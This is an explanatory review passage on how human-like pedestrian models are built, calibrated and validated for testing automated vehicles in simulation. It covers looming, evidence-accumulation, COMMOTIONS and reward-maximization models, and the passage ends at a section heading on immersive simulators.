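# Human-like pedestrian models for testing automated vehicles: how they are validated and what trust in them would require

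## Why automated vehicles are tested against simulated pedestrians

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle driven by software. Sensors detect what is around it, and a part of the software called the driving policy uses their data to determine when to brake, how fast to approach a crossing, whether to wait for somebody at the kerb, and how the vehicle moves in general. Developers do much of their testing in simulation, where a computer generates the street, the traffic and the pedestrians. For a long time, these simulated pedestrians followed scripts or simple rules of movement. Newer programs, called human-like pedestrian models, simulate crossing decisions that are meant to match those of real people, including their errors and the differences between individuals. Researchers have fitted several of these models to data from volunteers who crossed virtual roads in headsets or projection rooms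 that show a street at full scale. How far developers can trust tests against such models is an open question.

### Too few dangerous encounters on the road

Pedestrians account for about 22% of road deaths worldwide, according to a 2013 World Health Organization figure cited in *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Yueyang Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026). But deaths of any kind are so rare per mile driven that a vehicle's safety can't be tested simply by driving it and counting them.

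In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. At that rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ, where R is the chance for a single mile, and it falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A developer would therefore need to drive at least that far without a death to claim with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. These figures cover all road deaths. If pedestrians made up 22% of American road deaths too, the 275 million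 miles would rise to about 1.25 billion for pedestrian deaths alone.

Fleets have grown since, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over that distance its cars were in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, or one per 39 million miles. The company calculates that average human drivers would have had 93. This is strong evidence about the cars that drove those miles, but it came only after the company had put them on the street. Seven is also a small count, and chance alone could produce it if the true average were anywhere from about three to about fourteen. An engineer who changes how the car approaches zebra crossings cannot wait tens of millions of miles for another such crash to learn whether the change helped.

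Staging dangerous encounters would mean asking people to step in front of moving cars. Simulation removes that danger and lets developers repeat an encounter many times with small changes to the speed of the car or the pedestrian.

### Recordings that cannot react

The easiest way to get realistic behaviour in a simulation is to use a recording. Test vehicles log the traffic around them, and a simulator can replay the log with new driving software in place of the original driver. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReactSim-Bench* that this works only if the vehicle under test repeats the recorded drive. While it does, replay is as close to real behaviour as a simulation gets. If it departs from the recorded path or speed, the road users around it still move as they did in response to the original car.

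A pedestrian replayed from a recording does not react to the vehicle under test. Suppose a woman was recorded stepping off the kerb because a driver slowed down for her. If the software under test keeps its speed, she still steps out, and the simulator logs a collision that a real person would probably have avoided by waiting. If she was instead recorded waiting for a driver who did not slow, she keeps waiting even when the software stops for her, so testers cannot learn whether people would understand how it yields.

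The clearest numbers are for surrounding cars rather than pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues built 2,636 scenarios in which the vehicle departs from the recording by taking another turn, shifting sideways or changing speed. Replaying the other cars as recorded led to a collision in 83.46% of them. The researchers chose scenarios likely to produce conflict, so the figure shows that the problem exists but not how often it would occur in ordinary testing. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four driving policies through scenes rebuilt from real drives. Under replay, 39 to 47% of the runs ended in a collision, mostly through no fault of the policy, because recorded cars drove into the back of a vehicle that had left its recorded path. When the researchers let the other cars brake, collisions of that kind fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs. Collisions caused by the policies rose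 from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance.

So a useful test has to be closed-loop, meaning that the vehicle and the pedestrian each respond to what the other does. The difficulty is then to specify a rule for how the pedestrian reacts.

### CARLA and its built-in walker

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. A user picks a town map and some traffic, connects the driving software and lets it drive. The simulator comes with its own pedestrians. *Release 0.9.6* (2019) introduced walkers that find their way along pavements automatically, with a note that they could not yet cross a road by themselves.

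Simulated pedestrians in CARLA can now cross roads, and the source code shows how. Each walker receives a destination and a top speed, and the simulator computes a route. Whether that route may cross a road is random, but the user sets the share of walkers allowed to cross, from none to all (*Navigation.cpp*). Where the route leaves the pavement for the road, the simulator inserts a stop of up to 60 seconds, after which the walker heads for a new random destination instead (*WalkerManager.cpp*). During the stop, the walker waits while the cars' traffic light is green or yellow, or while a vehicle is within 6 metres in the direction of the crossing. If both conditions clear in time, it crosses, with some simple steering around obstacles (*WalkerEvent.cpp*).

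That 6-metre check is the closest thing the walker has to a crossing decision, and it does not account for the car's speed. It holds the walker back for a stationary car 5 metres away but not for a car 7 metres away travelling at 30 km/h. At that speed, a car covers 6 metres in 0.72 seconds. A walker moving at 1.39 metres per second, the default in CARLA's *WalkerController.h*, covers about one metre in the same time.

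Yueyang Wang and colleagues write that CARLA's walker has no decision making, no prediction of vehicle motion and no behavioural model of crossing, which is fair if "decision" means weighing a gap in traffic. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Ruofeng Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) compare pedestrian models and credit the walker with hesitating and with breaking off a crossing, but not with crossing more readily when the approaching car will take longer to arrive. Many studies have found this pattern in people.

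Later work on CARLA has largely focused on how things look. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, which announces the September 2025 version, lists more lifelike images, left-hand traffic and a wheelchair that most of the simulated pedestrians can use. The wheelchair helps developers test whether their software mistakes wheelchair users for cyclists, but not whether the car yields in time.

Some researchers have gone to the opposite extreme and built adversarial pedestrians, which they choose or train to make the vehicle fail. Human-like models are meant to behave in a way that falls between these and pedestrians that hardly look.

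### Measuring a crossing

To say whether a simulated pedestrian behaves like a person, one has to measure the crossing. Picture a pedestrian at the kerb and a car approaching at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. At the moment the previous car passes, this one is 50 metres from the crossing point. Its time to arrival (TTA) is the time it needs to get there at its present speed: 50 divided by 8.33, so 6 seconds. (A car at 60 km/h has the same TTA from 100 metres.)

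Crossing in front of the car is called gap acceptance. Researchers usually report it as the percentage of people who cross at a given time to arrival (TTA), such as 6 seconds. If the pedestrian steps out one second after the previous car has passed, the crossing initiation time is 1 second. Counting from the moment the car first came into view would give a different figure for the same step, so the figure can be interpreted only if the starting event is known.

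Post-encroachment time (PET) is the interval between one road user leaving the conflict point, where their paths cross, and the other arriving there. If a pedestrian clears that point after 4 seconds and a car, keeping its speed, reaches it after 6, the PET is 2 seconds. A small PET means a near miss, and Yueyang Wang and colleagues treat anything under 1.5 seconds as unsafe. PET depends on what both road users do. If the car had braked and arrived after 9 seconds, the PET would have been 5 seconds, even though the pedestrian made the same decision. A longer PET is not always better. The same researchers point out that it may only mean the car braked far too early.

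Small differences in set-up can make comparisons between studies unreliable. Yueyang Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the TTA values from their simulations with those from studies in which people decide at the kerb, because their simulated pedestrian starts 2 metres back from the kerb and needs extra time to reach the road.

### Calibration, validation and two kinds of validity

Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits a set of human data. Validation means checking the model, for a stated use, against evidence not used to build it. A close fit to the calibration data is not validation, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything.

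Li and colleagues calibrated and validated the pedestrian model in AETHER. At every instant, a pedestrian near the kerb has some probability of stepping out, which depends on factors including the gap to the approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, and how long the pedestrian has waited. They calibrated the weights of these factors on people entering the road in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, then checked the model on data they had held back. Its negative log-likelihood, an error score that is higher when the model gives lower probability to what actually happened, was 0.13, against 0.30 for a model in which the chance of stepping out never changes. This is modest validation, showing that the model predicts when people step out in recordings of the same sort. However, they had to assume the weight for yielding because the recordings held too few yielding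 vehicles to estimate it, and the effect of yielding is exactly what a developer would want to test with such a pedestrian.

Simulators that people walk in also need validation, and the literature distinguishes two standards. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if its values equal those in real traffic. It has relative validity if effects have the same direction or pattern, even if the values differ. Suppose, for example, that lengthening a gap in traffic from 4 to 6 seconds raises acceptance from 20% to 50% in a headset and from 35% to 70% on a street. The headset has only relative validity for gap acceptance, because it gets the effect of gap length roughly right but the acceptance rates wrong. The same headset might do better or worse on another measure, such as crossing initiation time.

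### Four inferences behind a verdict

When a developer concludes from a simulated test that a driving policy is safe around pedestrians, and the pedestrian model came out of a simulator experiment, the conclusion rests on four inferences:

1. People act in the simulator as they do on the street.
2. The model acts like those people.
3. The model still acts like people when it meets a vehicle that played no part in the fitting.
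4. The encounters in the test stand for the encounters on the road.

The work of Yueyang Wang and colleagues shows how unevenly evidence can fall across these. Their pedestrian is COMMOTIONS, a model that Markkula and colleagues published in 2023. Its validation consisted of reproducing known patterns of interaction and matching the outcomes of encounters between pedestrians and drivers in a distributed simulator, a set-up in which two people in linked simulators meet in one virtual scene. This supports the claim that the model acts like the volunteers. It cannot show whether the volunteers would have done the same on a street. The drivers in that experiment were also human, and Yueyang Wang and colleagues then set the model against two automated controllers with their own ways of braking. As for the encounters, the first tests put one pedestrian and one car on a straight road at 30 km/h,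 with starting TTAs of 6, 10, 14 and 18 seconds in equal numbers. Those values vary the time pressure neatly, but a city does not deal them out in equal shares. (The researchers call the study a proof of concept and ask for validation against larger sets of natural traffic data.)

Fitting a model to street recordings avoids having to assume that people behave the same way in a simulator as on the street. But recorded close calls are scarce, as Ruofeng Wang and colleagues note, so the model has to extrapolate in the encounters that matter most. They also argue that a pedestrian model needs to adapt to local norms, so evidence from one city may not apply in another.

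### Finding faults, comparing policies, estimating risk

How much of this a developer needs depends on the purpose of the test, and finding faults needs the least. If the software drives into a simulated pedestrian, an engineer can review the run and judge whether a person could have done what the pedestrian did. One plausible crash justifies a repair, however rare such crashes would be. A poor model wastes effort or leads to a repair that makes the car too cautious around behaviour that real pedestrians don't show. A run without crashes proves little, because the model may never do what would have exposed the fault.

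Comparing two driving policies takes more trust, although an error that affects both equally can cancel out. In the experiment of Li and colleagues, the four policies ranked in the same order under replay and under reactive traffic, even though most of the replay collisions were artefacts (neighbours in the ranking were too close to separate). Errors don't cancel when the policies differ in the very respect that the model gets wrong. For example, one policy might slow early and gently while another brakes late and hard, and both might be tested against a pedestrian model that doesn't respond to deceleration. Real people might find the early braking much easier to read and start crossing sooner, but the simulation would show none of that advantage. The comparison therefore needs relative validity for the particular difference between the two policies.

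Estimating how often a policy will hit someone requires all four inferences to hold in absolute terms. The expected number of collisions per mile is the sum, over all kinds of encounter, of how often each kind occurs per mile times the probability that it ends in a collision. If a driverless taxi met one crossing pedestrian per mile, Waymo's record would be one injury in about 39 million encounters. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers can provide good data on typical crossings but almost none on the one person in a hundred thousand who badly misjudges a car. A model could make such people ten times too common, and the collision estimate wrong by roughly a factor of ten, even if its gap-acceptance curve matched the human one.

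## Theory: how models reproduce the decision to cross

People in simulators cross more often in front of a faster car than a slower one, even when both would take the same time to arrive. For example, a car travelling at 25 km/h from 31.81 metres away and one travelling at 50 km/h from 63.61 metres away both have a time to arrival (TTA) of 4.58 seconds, but more people cross in front of the second. *Explaining unsafe pedestrian road crossing behaviours using a Psychophysics-based gap acceptance model* (Tian, Markkula and colleagues, 2022) cites video recordings and field tests with the same result. This habit is dangerous because a faster car does more damage if the pedestrian has misjudged it. It is also useful for checking pedestrian models, since a simulated pedestrian that uses TTA alone treats the two cars as identical. Researchers have built four main families of model of the crossing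 decision, and at least three of them produce this speed effect, each in a different way.

### Looming and the choice of a gap

As a car approaches, its image on the eye grows, slowly at first and then very fast. Psychologists call this growth looming and measure its rate in radians per second. For a car of width w coming straight at the observer with speed v from distance d, the image spans an angle of 2 arctan(w/2d). Differentiating with respect to time gives the looming rate:

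wv / (d² + w²/4)

If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, the slower one looms at about 0.0123 radians per second and the faster one at 0.0062. The higher speed doubles the numerator, but the greater distance roughly quadruples the denominator. More generally, a car with a TTA of T seconds is vT metres away, so its looming rate is about w/(vT²). At equal TTA, a car at twice the speed therefore looms half as fast. A pedestrian who judged danger by looming alone would treat the 50 km/h car at 3.24 seconds the same as the 25 km/h car at 4.58 seconds, and would lose 1.34 seconds of safety margin without noticing.

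Tian and colleagues use a fuller version of the geometry that includes the side of the car, which adds to the image because the pedestrian stands at the kerb and the car will pass to one side. For a car 1.8 metres wide and 4.95 metres long that passes 2.45 metres from the pedestrian, their equation gives about 0.016 radians per second for the slower car and 0.007 for the faster one, so the slower car still looms a little more than twice as fast.

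They then put the looming rate into a logistic regression, the standard tool for yes-or-no choices. If p is the probability that a person accepts the gap, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁f(looming) + u₀ + u₁f(looming)

where f is a mathematical transformation of the looming rate. Everybody shares β₀ and β₁. The u terms differ from person to person and follow a normal distribution, so some simulated people are bolder than others and some respond more strongly to looming. Suppose, for illustration, that f is the natural logarithm and β₁ is −2. Halving the looming rate then multiplies the odds of crossing by four, and somebody who accepts 40% of gaps in front of the slower car will accept 73% in front of the faster one.

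The comparison model was a conventional regression with separate coefficients for speed and time gap. Sixty people faced twelve combinations of speed and gap, six times each, in a CAVE, a room whose walls and floor show a virtual street that adjusts to the walker's head movements. Tian and colleagues found that the looming model accounted accurately for decisions across these combinations with two shared coefficients, whereas the conventional model has three. The regression can weight speed against time gap in whatever ratio best fits the data, but the looming formula sets that ratio in advance. The looming model's accuracy despite this constraint is reasonable evidence that something like looming plays a part in the decision.

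One older explanation was that people go by distance alone. That does not explain why the time gap also matters, and the same cars can rank differently by looming than by distance. A 25 km/h car 6.87 seconds away is nearer than the 50 km/h car at 4.58 seconds (47.71 metres against 63.61), but it looms slightly more slowly, at 0.0055 radians per second. Another explanation, which Tian and colleagues trace to Petzoldt, was that people misjudge TTA and then decide on the misjudged value. Against this, Tian and colleagues cite an experiment in which speed affected people's estimates of TTA differently from their crossing decisions.

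The model covers only cars at constant speed, and it gives one probability per gap without predicting when the pedestrian steps out. A follow-up, *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023), extends it to a stream of cars and uses looming to model when pedestrians start to cross as well. Braking cars are harder to model because, as Crosato, Tian and colleagues (2023) point out in *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, pedestrians cannot tell from the looming rate when a car will arrive, which they need to know to judge whether it can stop in time.

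### Evidence that builds up to a decision

Evidence accumulation models treat a decision as a process that takes time, so they can account for a car that starts to brake while the pedestrian is still deciding whether to cross. In these models, noisy evidence for an action builds up, and the person acts when it reaches a threshold. Psychologists developed them for laboratory tasks such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, where the evidence usually stays constant during a trial.

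Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, applied it to crossing. Their simulated pedestrian combines several cues into a generalised TTA, here called G:

G = T + b₁(D/v₀ − T) + b₂(Ṫ + 1)

T is the TTA, Ṫ its rate of change and D the car's distance. The researchers set v₀, the speed at which the pedestrian expects cars to travel, at 50 km/h. Evidence A for crossing then changes as

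dA/dt = arctan(m(G − G₀)) − αA + noise

and the pedestrian goes as soon as A passes the threshold. Evidence flows in when G is above a critical value G₀ and drains away when G is below it. The arctangent limits how fast this can happen, and α makes old evidence fade. Once the car has gone by, the model sets G to infinity and evidence flows in at the maximum rate, which produces a second wave of crossings behind the car.

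The speed effect comes from b₁, which the researchers estimated at 0.75. This puts three quarters of the weight on how soon the car would arrive if it were doing 50 km/h, and one quarter on the true TTA. For the faster car, both times are 4.58 seconds, so G is 4.58. The slower car would take 2.29 seconds at 50 km/h, so its G is 2.86. With the fitted values of m (0.59) and G₀ (1.64), evidence starts to flow in at 1.05 per second for the faster car and 0.62 for the slower one. If those rates lasted, fading would hold the average evidence at 0.57 and 0.34. Both are below the threshold of 0.84, so a crossing in front of either car depends on noise pushing the evidence up, and the push required is smaller for the faster car.

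The model accounts for braking by multiplying Ṫ + 1 by b₂. The TTA of a car at constant speed falls by one second every second, so Ṫ + 1 is zero, and it becomes positive when the car slows. If the faster car begins braking at 63.61 metres so as to stop 4 metres short of the pedestrian, Ṫ + 1 is 0.53 at first. With the fitted b₂ of 0.59, this is equivalent to 0.31 seconds of extra TTA.

The data came from 20 people in headsets, who pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Each made 14 usable decisions, including those about the pair of cars above. The model's log-likelihood, where higher is better, was −420.7 without the distance and braking terms and −400.9 with both. Adding either term alone improved it only slightly. The full model, with eight fitted parameters, predicted mean crossing times with an average error of 0.22 seconds for cars at constant speed and 0.47 seconds for cars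 that yielded.

Pekkanen and colleagues also tried the model on a second group, 40 people who walked between two cars in a CAVE. With its parameters unchanged, the model fit very poorly (log-likelihood −10,820), mostly because people began to step out just before the first car had passed them, which the model did not allow for. Re-estimating the moment at which a car counts as past raised the log-likelihood to −7,326, and adding a parameter for flashing headlights raised it to −7,151. The other parameters kept their old values, and the average error for yielding cars that didn't flash was 0.44 seconds, about the same as in the first group. This is a success, but when the model is used to test driving software, there are no human data with which to notice and correct such a fault.

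The simulated crossing times were also more spread out than the human ones. Some parameters were so strongly correlated (up to 0.92) that quite different settings would fit about equally well, and the researchers drew conclusions only about the distance and braking weights. They also fitted one set of parameters to all participants, ignoring differences between individuals.

Researchers often pool participants in this way. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), by Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation to drivers and pedestrians, and 14 of them fitted a single set of parameters to all participants. Seven compared accumulation with a rule that triggers action when some cue crosses a fixed level. Five of the seven favoured accumulation, mostly in braking and steering. One, a pedestrian study, favoured the fixed-level rule. It reused Pekkanen and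 colleagues' model without refitting it, and the model matched people's behaviour in fewer conditions than one based on a perceptual threshold. The field is small, and Bontje and colleagues are largely reviewing their own work, since 23 of the 28 publications have at least one of them as a co-author.

Researchers have not settled on one accumulation model. Theisen, Schießl and Einhäuser (2024), in *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions*, compared several, and according to Bontje and colleagues, which model came out best depended on the statistical criterion. When Theisen and colleagues let the threshold differ between conditions, it was lowest at intermediate times to arrival. Pekkanen and colleagues' model cannot produce this pattern because its threshold is fixed.

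### COMMOTIONS: weighing each possible move

In both of these models, the researcher decides which cues affect crossing and how. COMMOTIONS, which Yueyang Wang and colleagues used in the tests described earlier, starts at an earlier stage, with what the pedestrian can see and what they want. In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* (2023), Markkula, Lin and colleagues built the model from theories that psychologists had mostly tested separately. The same model can control a driver, so two copies can interact in a simulation.

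At each time step the simulated pedestrian goes through four stages:

1. **Seeing.** The pedestrian receives a noisy reading of the car's position. In one version the noise is a constant error in the visual angle, which makes distant cars harder to place. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a new measurement according to how reliable each is, turns successive readings into a belief about the car's position and speed. The pedestrian then acts on a random draw from that belief instead of its average.
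2. **Guessing what the driver will do.** The model assigns a probability to each thing the driver might do, such as yielding or going first. The probability rises if the behaviour would pay off for the driver and if the car's movement so far agrees with it.
3. **Valuing each move.** For each possible change of walking speed, the model adds up future rewards, with later ones counting for less. Progress earns reward, while high speed and hard acceleration cost some. It does this for passing first and for passing second, and keeps the better result.
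4. **Committing.** A running value for each move absorbs the new estimates bit by bit. The pedestrian changes speed only when some move has beaten "carry on as before" by a set margin.

The second and third stages meet in a weighted average. If V(a|b) is the value of move a when the driver does b, and P(b|a) is the probability of b given that move, then

V(a) = Σ P(b|a) × V(a|b)

Say stepping out is worth 0.6 if the driver yields and −0.8 if not, and the pedestrian puts the chance of yielding at 70%. Stepping out is then worth 0.42 − 0.24, or 0.18. At 50% it would be worth −0.10. The fourth stage is a form of evidence accumulation:

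new running value = (1 − r) × old running value + r × V(a) + noise

with r equal to the time step divided by a time constant. A short time constant makes a pedestrian who reacts quickly to each new glimpse of the car.

Markkula and colleagues began by listing five known patterns of behaviour rather than by fitting the model to data. These included pedestrians slowing down before crossing in front of a car and drivers stopping early to signal that someone can cross. To find which components a model needs to reproduce these patterns, they switched components on and off in 36 noise-free versions and ran each over a grid of up to 100,000 parameter settings. Versions with a horizon of only half a second never produced early stopping, which required both long-range valuation and a driver who considers how their own braking changes the pedestrian's choice.

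Simulated pedestrians hesitated in front of a car that did not yield only when the model added noise to their perception. Random noise in the values they assigned to their options made them speed up as often as slow down. Suppose a pedestrian needs 3.5 seconds to cross and the car is 4 seconds away. If the pedestrian estimates 5 seconds, crossing looks only slightly more attractive than it is, but if the estimate is 3 seconds, crossing appears to lead to a collision. Equal errors in either direction therefore make crossing look worse on average, and the pedestrian holds back.

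The next check used crossings by 60 people in a CAVE. When the second car braked, the times at which people crossed behind the first car had two peaks, one soon after the gap opened and one as the second car came almost to a stop. Only model versions with both the Kalman filter and accumulation produced two peaks. Markkula and colleagues then used the simplest successful version to predict who would pass first in 1,280 encounters between paired human drivers and pedestrians. The predictions followed the human results well across time gaps, both with and without a zebra crossing. The researchers did not fit the model to data from either experiment, but they used the first to choose among versions, so only the second tests the model on new data. They also excluded parameter settings under which a road user became permanently stuck.

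Those parameter sets serve as an artificial population, each representing one individual with its own eyesight, patience and other traits. In the simulated CAVE experiment, 500 of these individuals each met every scenario six times, as the human volunteers did. Because of the noise, the same individual could cross on one occasion and wait on the next.

This gives a developer variety, but no assurance that it matches the variety among real people, because nobody measured how many people resemble each parameter set. The researchers kept the sets that showed enough of the target patterns, and they deliberately set a loose requirement (three of the five patterns in the noiseless tests) to preserve differences. If 2% of the artificial population steps out recklessly, that figure results from the grid and the selection rules, so using it to estimate collisions per mile would be a mistake.

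### Learning to cross with imperfect eyes

Computational rationality is the theory that people behave about as well as they can, given the limits of their senses, minds and bodies. A modeller who accepts it can specify those limits and the pedestrian's goals, then have a learning algorithm search for the best behaviour under them. The modeller need not write down how pedestrians decide. Yueyang Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations*, first tried this with visual noise as the only limit. Yueyang Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, added a dislike of looming and included cars that yield. Both papers reuse Pekkanen and colleagues' data on button presses by 20 people wearing headsets.

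Formally, the pedestrian faces a partially observable Markov decision process. The true state consists of the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, but the pedestrian only receives observations of it. Every 0.1 seconds the pedestrian chooses "go" or "not go". Each choice changes the state and eventually brings a reward, and the pedestrian tries to maximize the total reward.

The observations carry a constant angular error σ. The pedestrian judges how far away the car is by how far below the horizon it appears, so the error in metres grows with distance. For a car at distance d and an eye height h of 1.6 metres it is roughly

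d × (1 − h / (d × tan(arctan(h/d) + σ)))

An angular error of 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) causes a distance error of 5.3 metres for the slower car at 31.81 metres and 18.1 metres for the faster one at 63.61 metres. A Kalman filter again turns the readings into estimates of position and speed, and passes on their uncertainty.

In the 2024 version, a collision costs 20 points. A safe crossing earns

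20 − 0.01t − c/T

where t is the time taken, T is the estimated TTA and c is the person's aversion to looming. Leaving noise aside, it is possible to work out what c does. At a TTA of 4.58 seconds, going at once earns 13.4 points for a person with a c of 30, and 9.1 points for one with a c of 50. Waiting for the car to pass brings nearly 20 points, but 46 steps later, and the algorithm discounts rewards by 1% per step, which leaves about 12.6. The first person goes and the second waits.

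The learning algorithm was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action and improves by trial and error over tens of thousands of simulated crossings. Because training a new network for every combination of σ and c would be slow, Yueyang Wang and colleagues gave σ and c to one network as extra inputs, so that it learned how to behave for any combination. For each participant, they then picked the combination, from a grid of about 100, that made the observed button presses most probable.

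They compared versions by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and charges for each fitted parameter, so lower is better.

| Version | Fitted parameters | AIC | Average error in mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect sight, no looming aversion | 0 | 2578 | 2.90 s |
| Looming aversion only | 20 | 1227 | 0.94 s |
| Visual noise only | 20 | 1215 | 1.30 s |
| Both, fitted to each person | 40 | 1146 | 0.34 s |
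| Both, one pair of values for everybody | 2 | 1098 | 0.36 s |

With perfect sight and no aversion, the simulated pedestrian crossed immediately in front of every car in the experiment, because it was just possible to do so safely. The combined version showed four patterns found in people. It crossed more readily at longer TTAs, in front of faster cars at the same TTA, and in front of yielding cars that stopped further away. The speed effect reversed in the fourth pattern. When a car that was already close began to yield, both people and the model crossed sooner if the car had initially been slow.

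The results hardly support Yueyang Wang and colleagues' description of the accumulation model's quantitative fit to these data as limited. On the same 280 decisions, Pekkanen and colleagues' accumulation model had an average error of 0.37 seconds with one set of parameters for everybody, against 0.36 for Wang and colleagues' newer model. Its log-likelihood was −400.9 against −547 (higher is better), though this comparison is rough because the two groups computed likelihoods by different numerical methods. The newer model comes close to the older one's fit with two fitted parameters, plus some rewards set by hand, instead of eight. It also reproduces the reversed speed effect, which Wang and colleagues do not credit to the older model.

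The model crosses more in front of the faster car only in versions with visual noise. The version with looming aversion alone showed no effect of speed on gap acceptance. Its looming term, 1/T, is the growth rate of the car's image divided by the image's size, which is 0.218 per second for both cars. Tian and colleagues instead use the growth rate itself, which differs between the two. Because the speed effect depends on visual noise, Yueyang Wang and colleagues argue that what others have called a bias is a sensible adaptation to imperfect sight. Their best interpretation is that the estimated TTA is more uncertain for slow cars, which makes caution worthwhile, though they admit that they cannot fully explain the effect.

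Some arithmetic suggests that noise in the eye is not enough to explain the speed effect either. The error of 5.3 metres for the slower car corresponds to 0.8 seconds of travel, and the 18.1 metres for the faster car to 1.3 seconds, so the raw readings are less certain for the faster car. But the Kalman filter starts with the same uncertainty in metres and in metres per second for every car, which is proportionally twice as large for the slower one. This starting assumption may explain much of the speed effect. If so, the effect is rational for a pedestrian who starts with those beliefs, but people may not.

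Part of any model's fit also comes from the training run rather than the theory. Separate networks for each combination of σ and c should learn the same best behaviour as a single shared network, but in 2024 they fit clearly worse (AIC 1225 against 1146). In the 2023 paper, the separate networks fit better than the shared one (57 against 79). At least some of these networks had therefore not reached the best possible behaviour.

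### One cautious person or a moment's caution

The last two rows of the table show that fitting each person separately hardly improved the predictions, and by AIC the improvement did not justify 38 extra parameters. The 2023 paper had found the opposite, with a lower AIC when each person had their own level of visual noise (57) than when all shared one (113). That comparison used only cars at constant speed. The later model also adds a random delay between deciding and moving, which may account for some of the variation that personal noise levels had captured. Fourteen button presses per person are also very little data for estimating individual differences, and the researchers note that human crossing times still varied more than the model's.

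This distinction affects how many pedestrians a driving policy encounters in testing, and when. Suppose that 10% of pedestrians accept a 3-second gap. Either one person in ten always accepts it and the others never do, or everybody accepts it one time in ten. The gap-acceptance curve is the same in both cases. Now suppose a stream of cars passes with five such gaps. In the first case, 10% of people have crossed by the end, all of them in the first gap. In the second, 41% have crossed, and a vehicle in the middle of the stream is much more likely to meet somebody stepping out.

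A person's caution can also change with circumstances. Ma, Yan and Ma (2026), in *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing*, studied people who had another mental task while deciding. A model in which this load weakened their response to the evidence described their decisions best, and recordings of brain activity supported it. A simulated population in which each individual has fixed parameters leaves out how the same person might decide differently while looking at a phone.

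### Whether mechanisms travel better than curves

A logistic curve in speed and time gap is much simpler than any of these models. The usual argument for the more elaborate ones is that a curve is reliable only where there are data, while a mechanism should carry over to new situations. Tian and colleagues' two regressions show how this could work. In the conventional one, each extra metre per second adds the same amount to the log-odds of crossing at any speed. In the looming model, going from 5 to 10 metres per second at equal TTA halves the looming rate, while going from 15 to 20 reduces it by only a quarter. The two can agree closely over the range of the experiment, roughly 11 to 16 metres per second, but they differ for an automated vehicle approaching a crossing at walking pace. The looming model will be more accurate there if people do respond to looming, but otherwise it has no advantage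 over the curve.

The evidence for accumulation models is mixed so far. The best support comes from COMMOTIONS' predictions for paired drivers and pedestrians, and Pekkanen and colleagues' transfer from headset to CAVE also counts, once repaired. But Bontje and colleagues report that a statistical regression predicted drivers' brake timing better than an accumulation model, and that Pekkanen and colleagues' model did only about as well as a neural network on crossing decisions. Only ten of the 28 publications they covered tested an accumulation model on data or conditions outside the fit. Models learned from traffic recordings are the other obvious alternatives, but they have their own trouble with situations missing from the recordings.

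Different mechanisms can lead to the same choices, so fitting the data better will not show which mechanism is right. Tian and colleagues, for example, get the speed effect from looming, Pekkanen and colleagues from a weight on distance, and Yueyang Wang and colleagues from uncertainty about what the pedestrian sees. Markkula and colleagues concede that people might be using simple rules of thumb that happen to give the same results as their model, without forecasting or valuing outcomes at all.

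For ordinary cars and adult pedestrians, the difference in mechanism may not matter much to a tester, who needs the behaviour to be right even if the reason for it is wrong. It matters when a test changes something that affects only one of the mechanisms. A lorry 2.5 metres wide looms 39% faster than a car 1.8 metres wide at the same speed and distance, so pedestrians in Tian and colleagues' model would be less willing to cross, while those in Pekkanen and colleagues' model would behave the same. For a child whose eyes are 1.1 metres above the ground, the formula in the learned model raises the error in judging the slower car's distance from 5.3 to 7.1 metres, while the other two models do not include eye height. Experiments that vary vehicle width or the viewer's height at a fixed speed and TTA could help distinguish the three models.

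The driving policy can be such a change. In the headset experiment behind two of these model families, the car followed a fixed programme whatever the participant did, and when it yielded it braked at a constant rate. Yueyang Wang and colleagues' simulated pedestrian learned its behaviour under these conditions, so it could gain nothing by edging forward to see whether the driver would slow down. With an automated vehicle that reacts to pedestrians, it could, and the best behaviour may then be different even if its eyesight and goals stay the same. The researchers suggest training pedestrian and driver together. Until someone does, the claim that the model's behaviour is the best possible within human limits holds only for cars that don't respond to pedestrians.

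## Experiments with people in immersive simulators

These models are based on the decisions of volunteers who stood in a laboratory and looked at a virtual street. Some volunteers walked across it, while others pressed a button. The car followed a fixed programme in some experiments and was driven by a person in others. These differences affect how people behave, and therefore the parameters of any model fitted to the results.

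### Projection rooms and headsets

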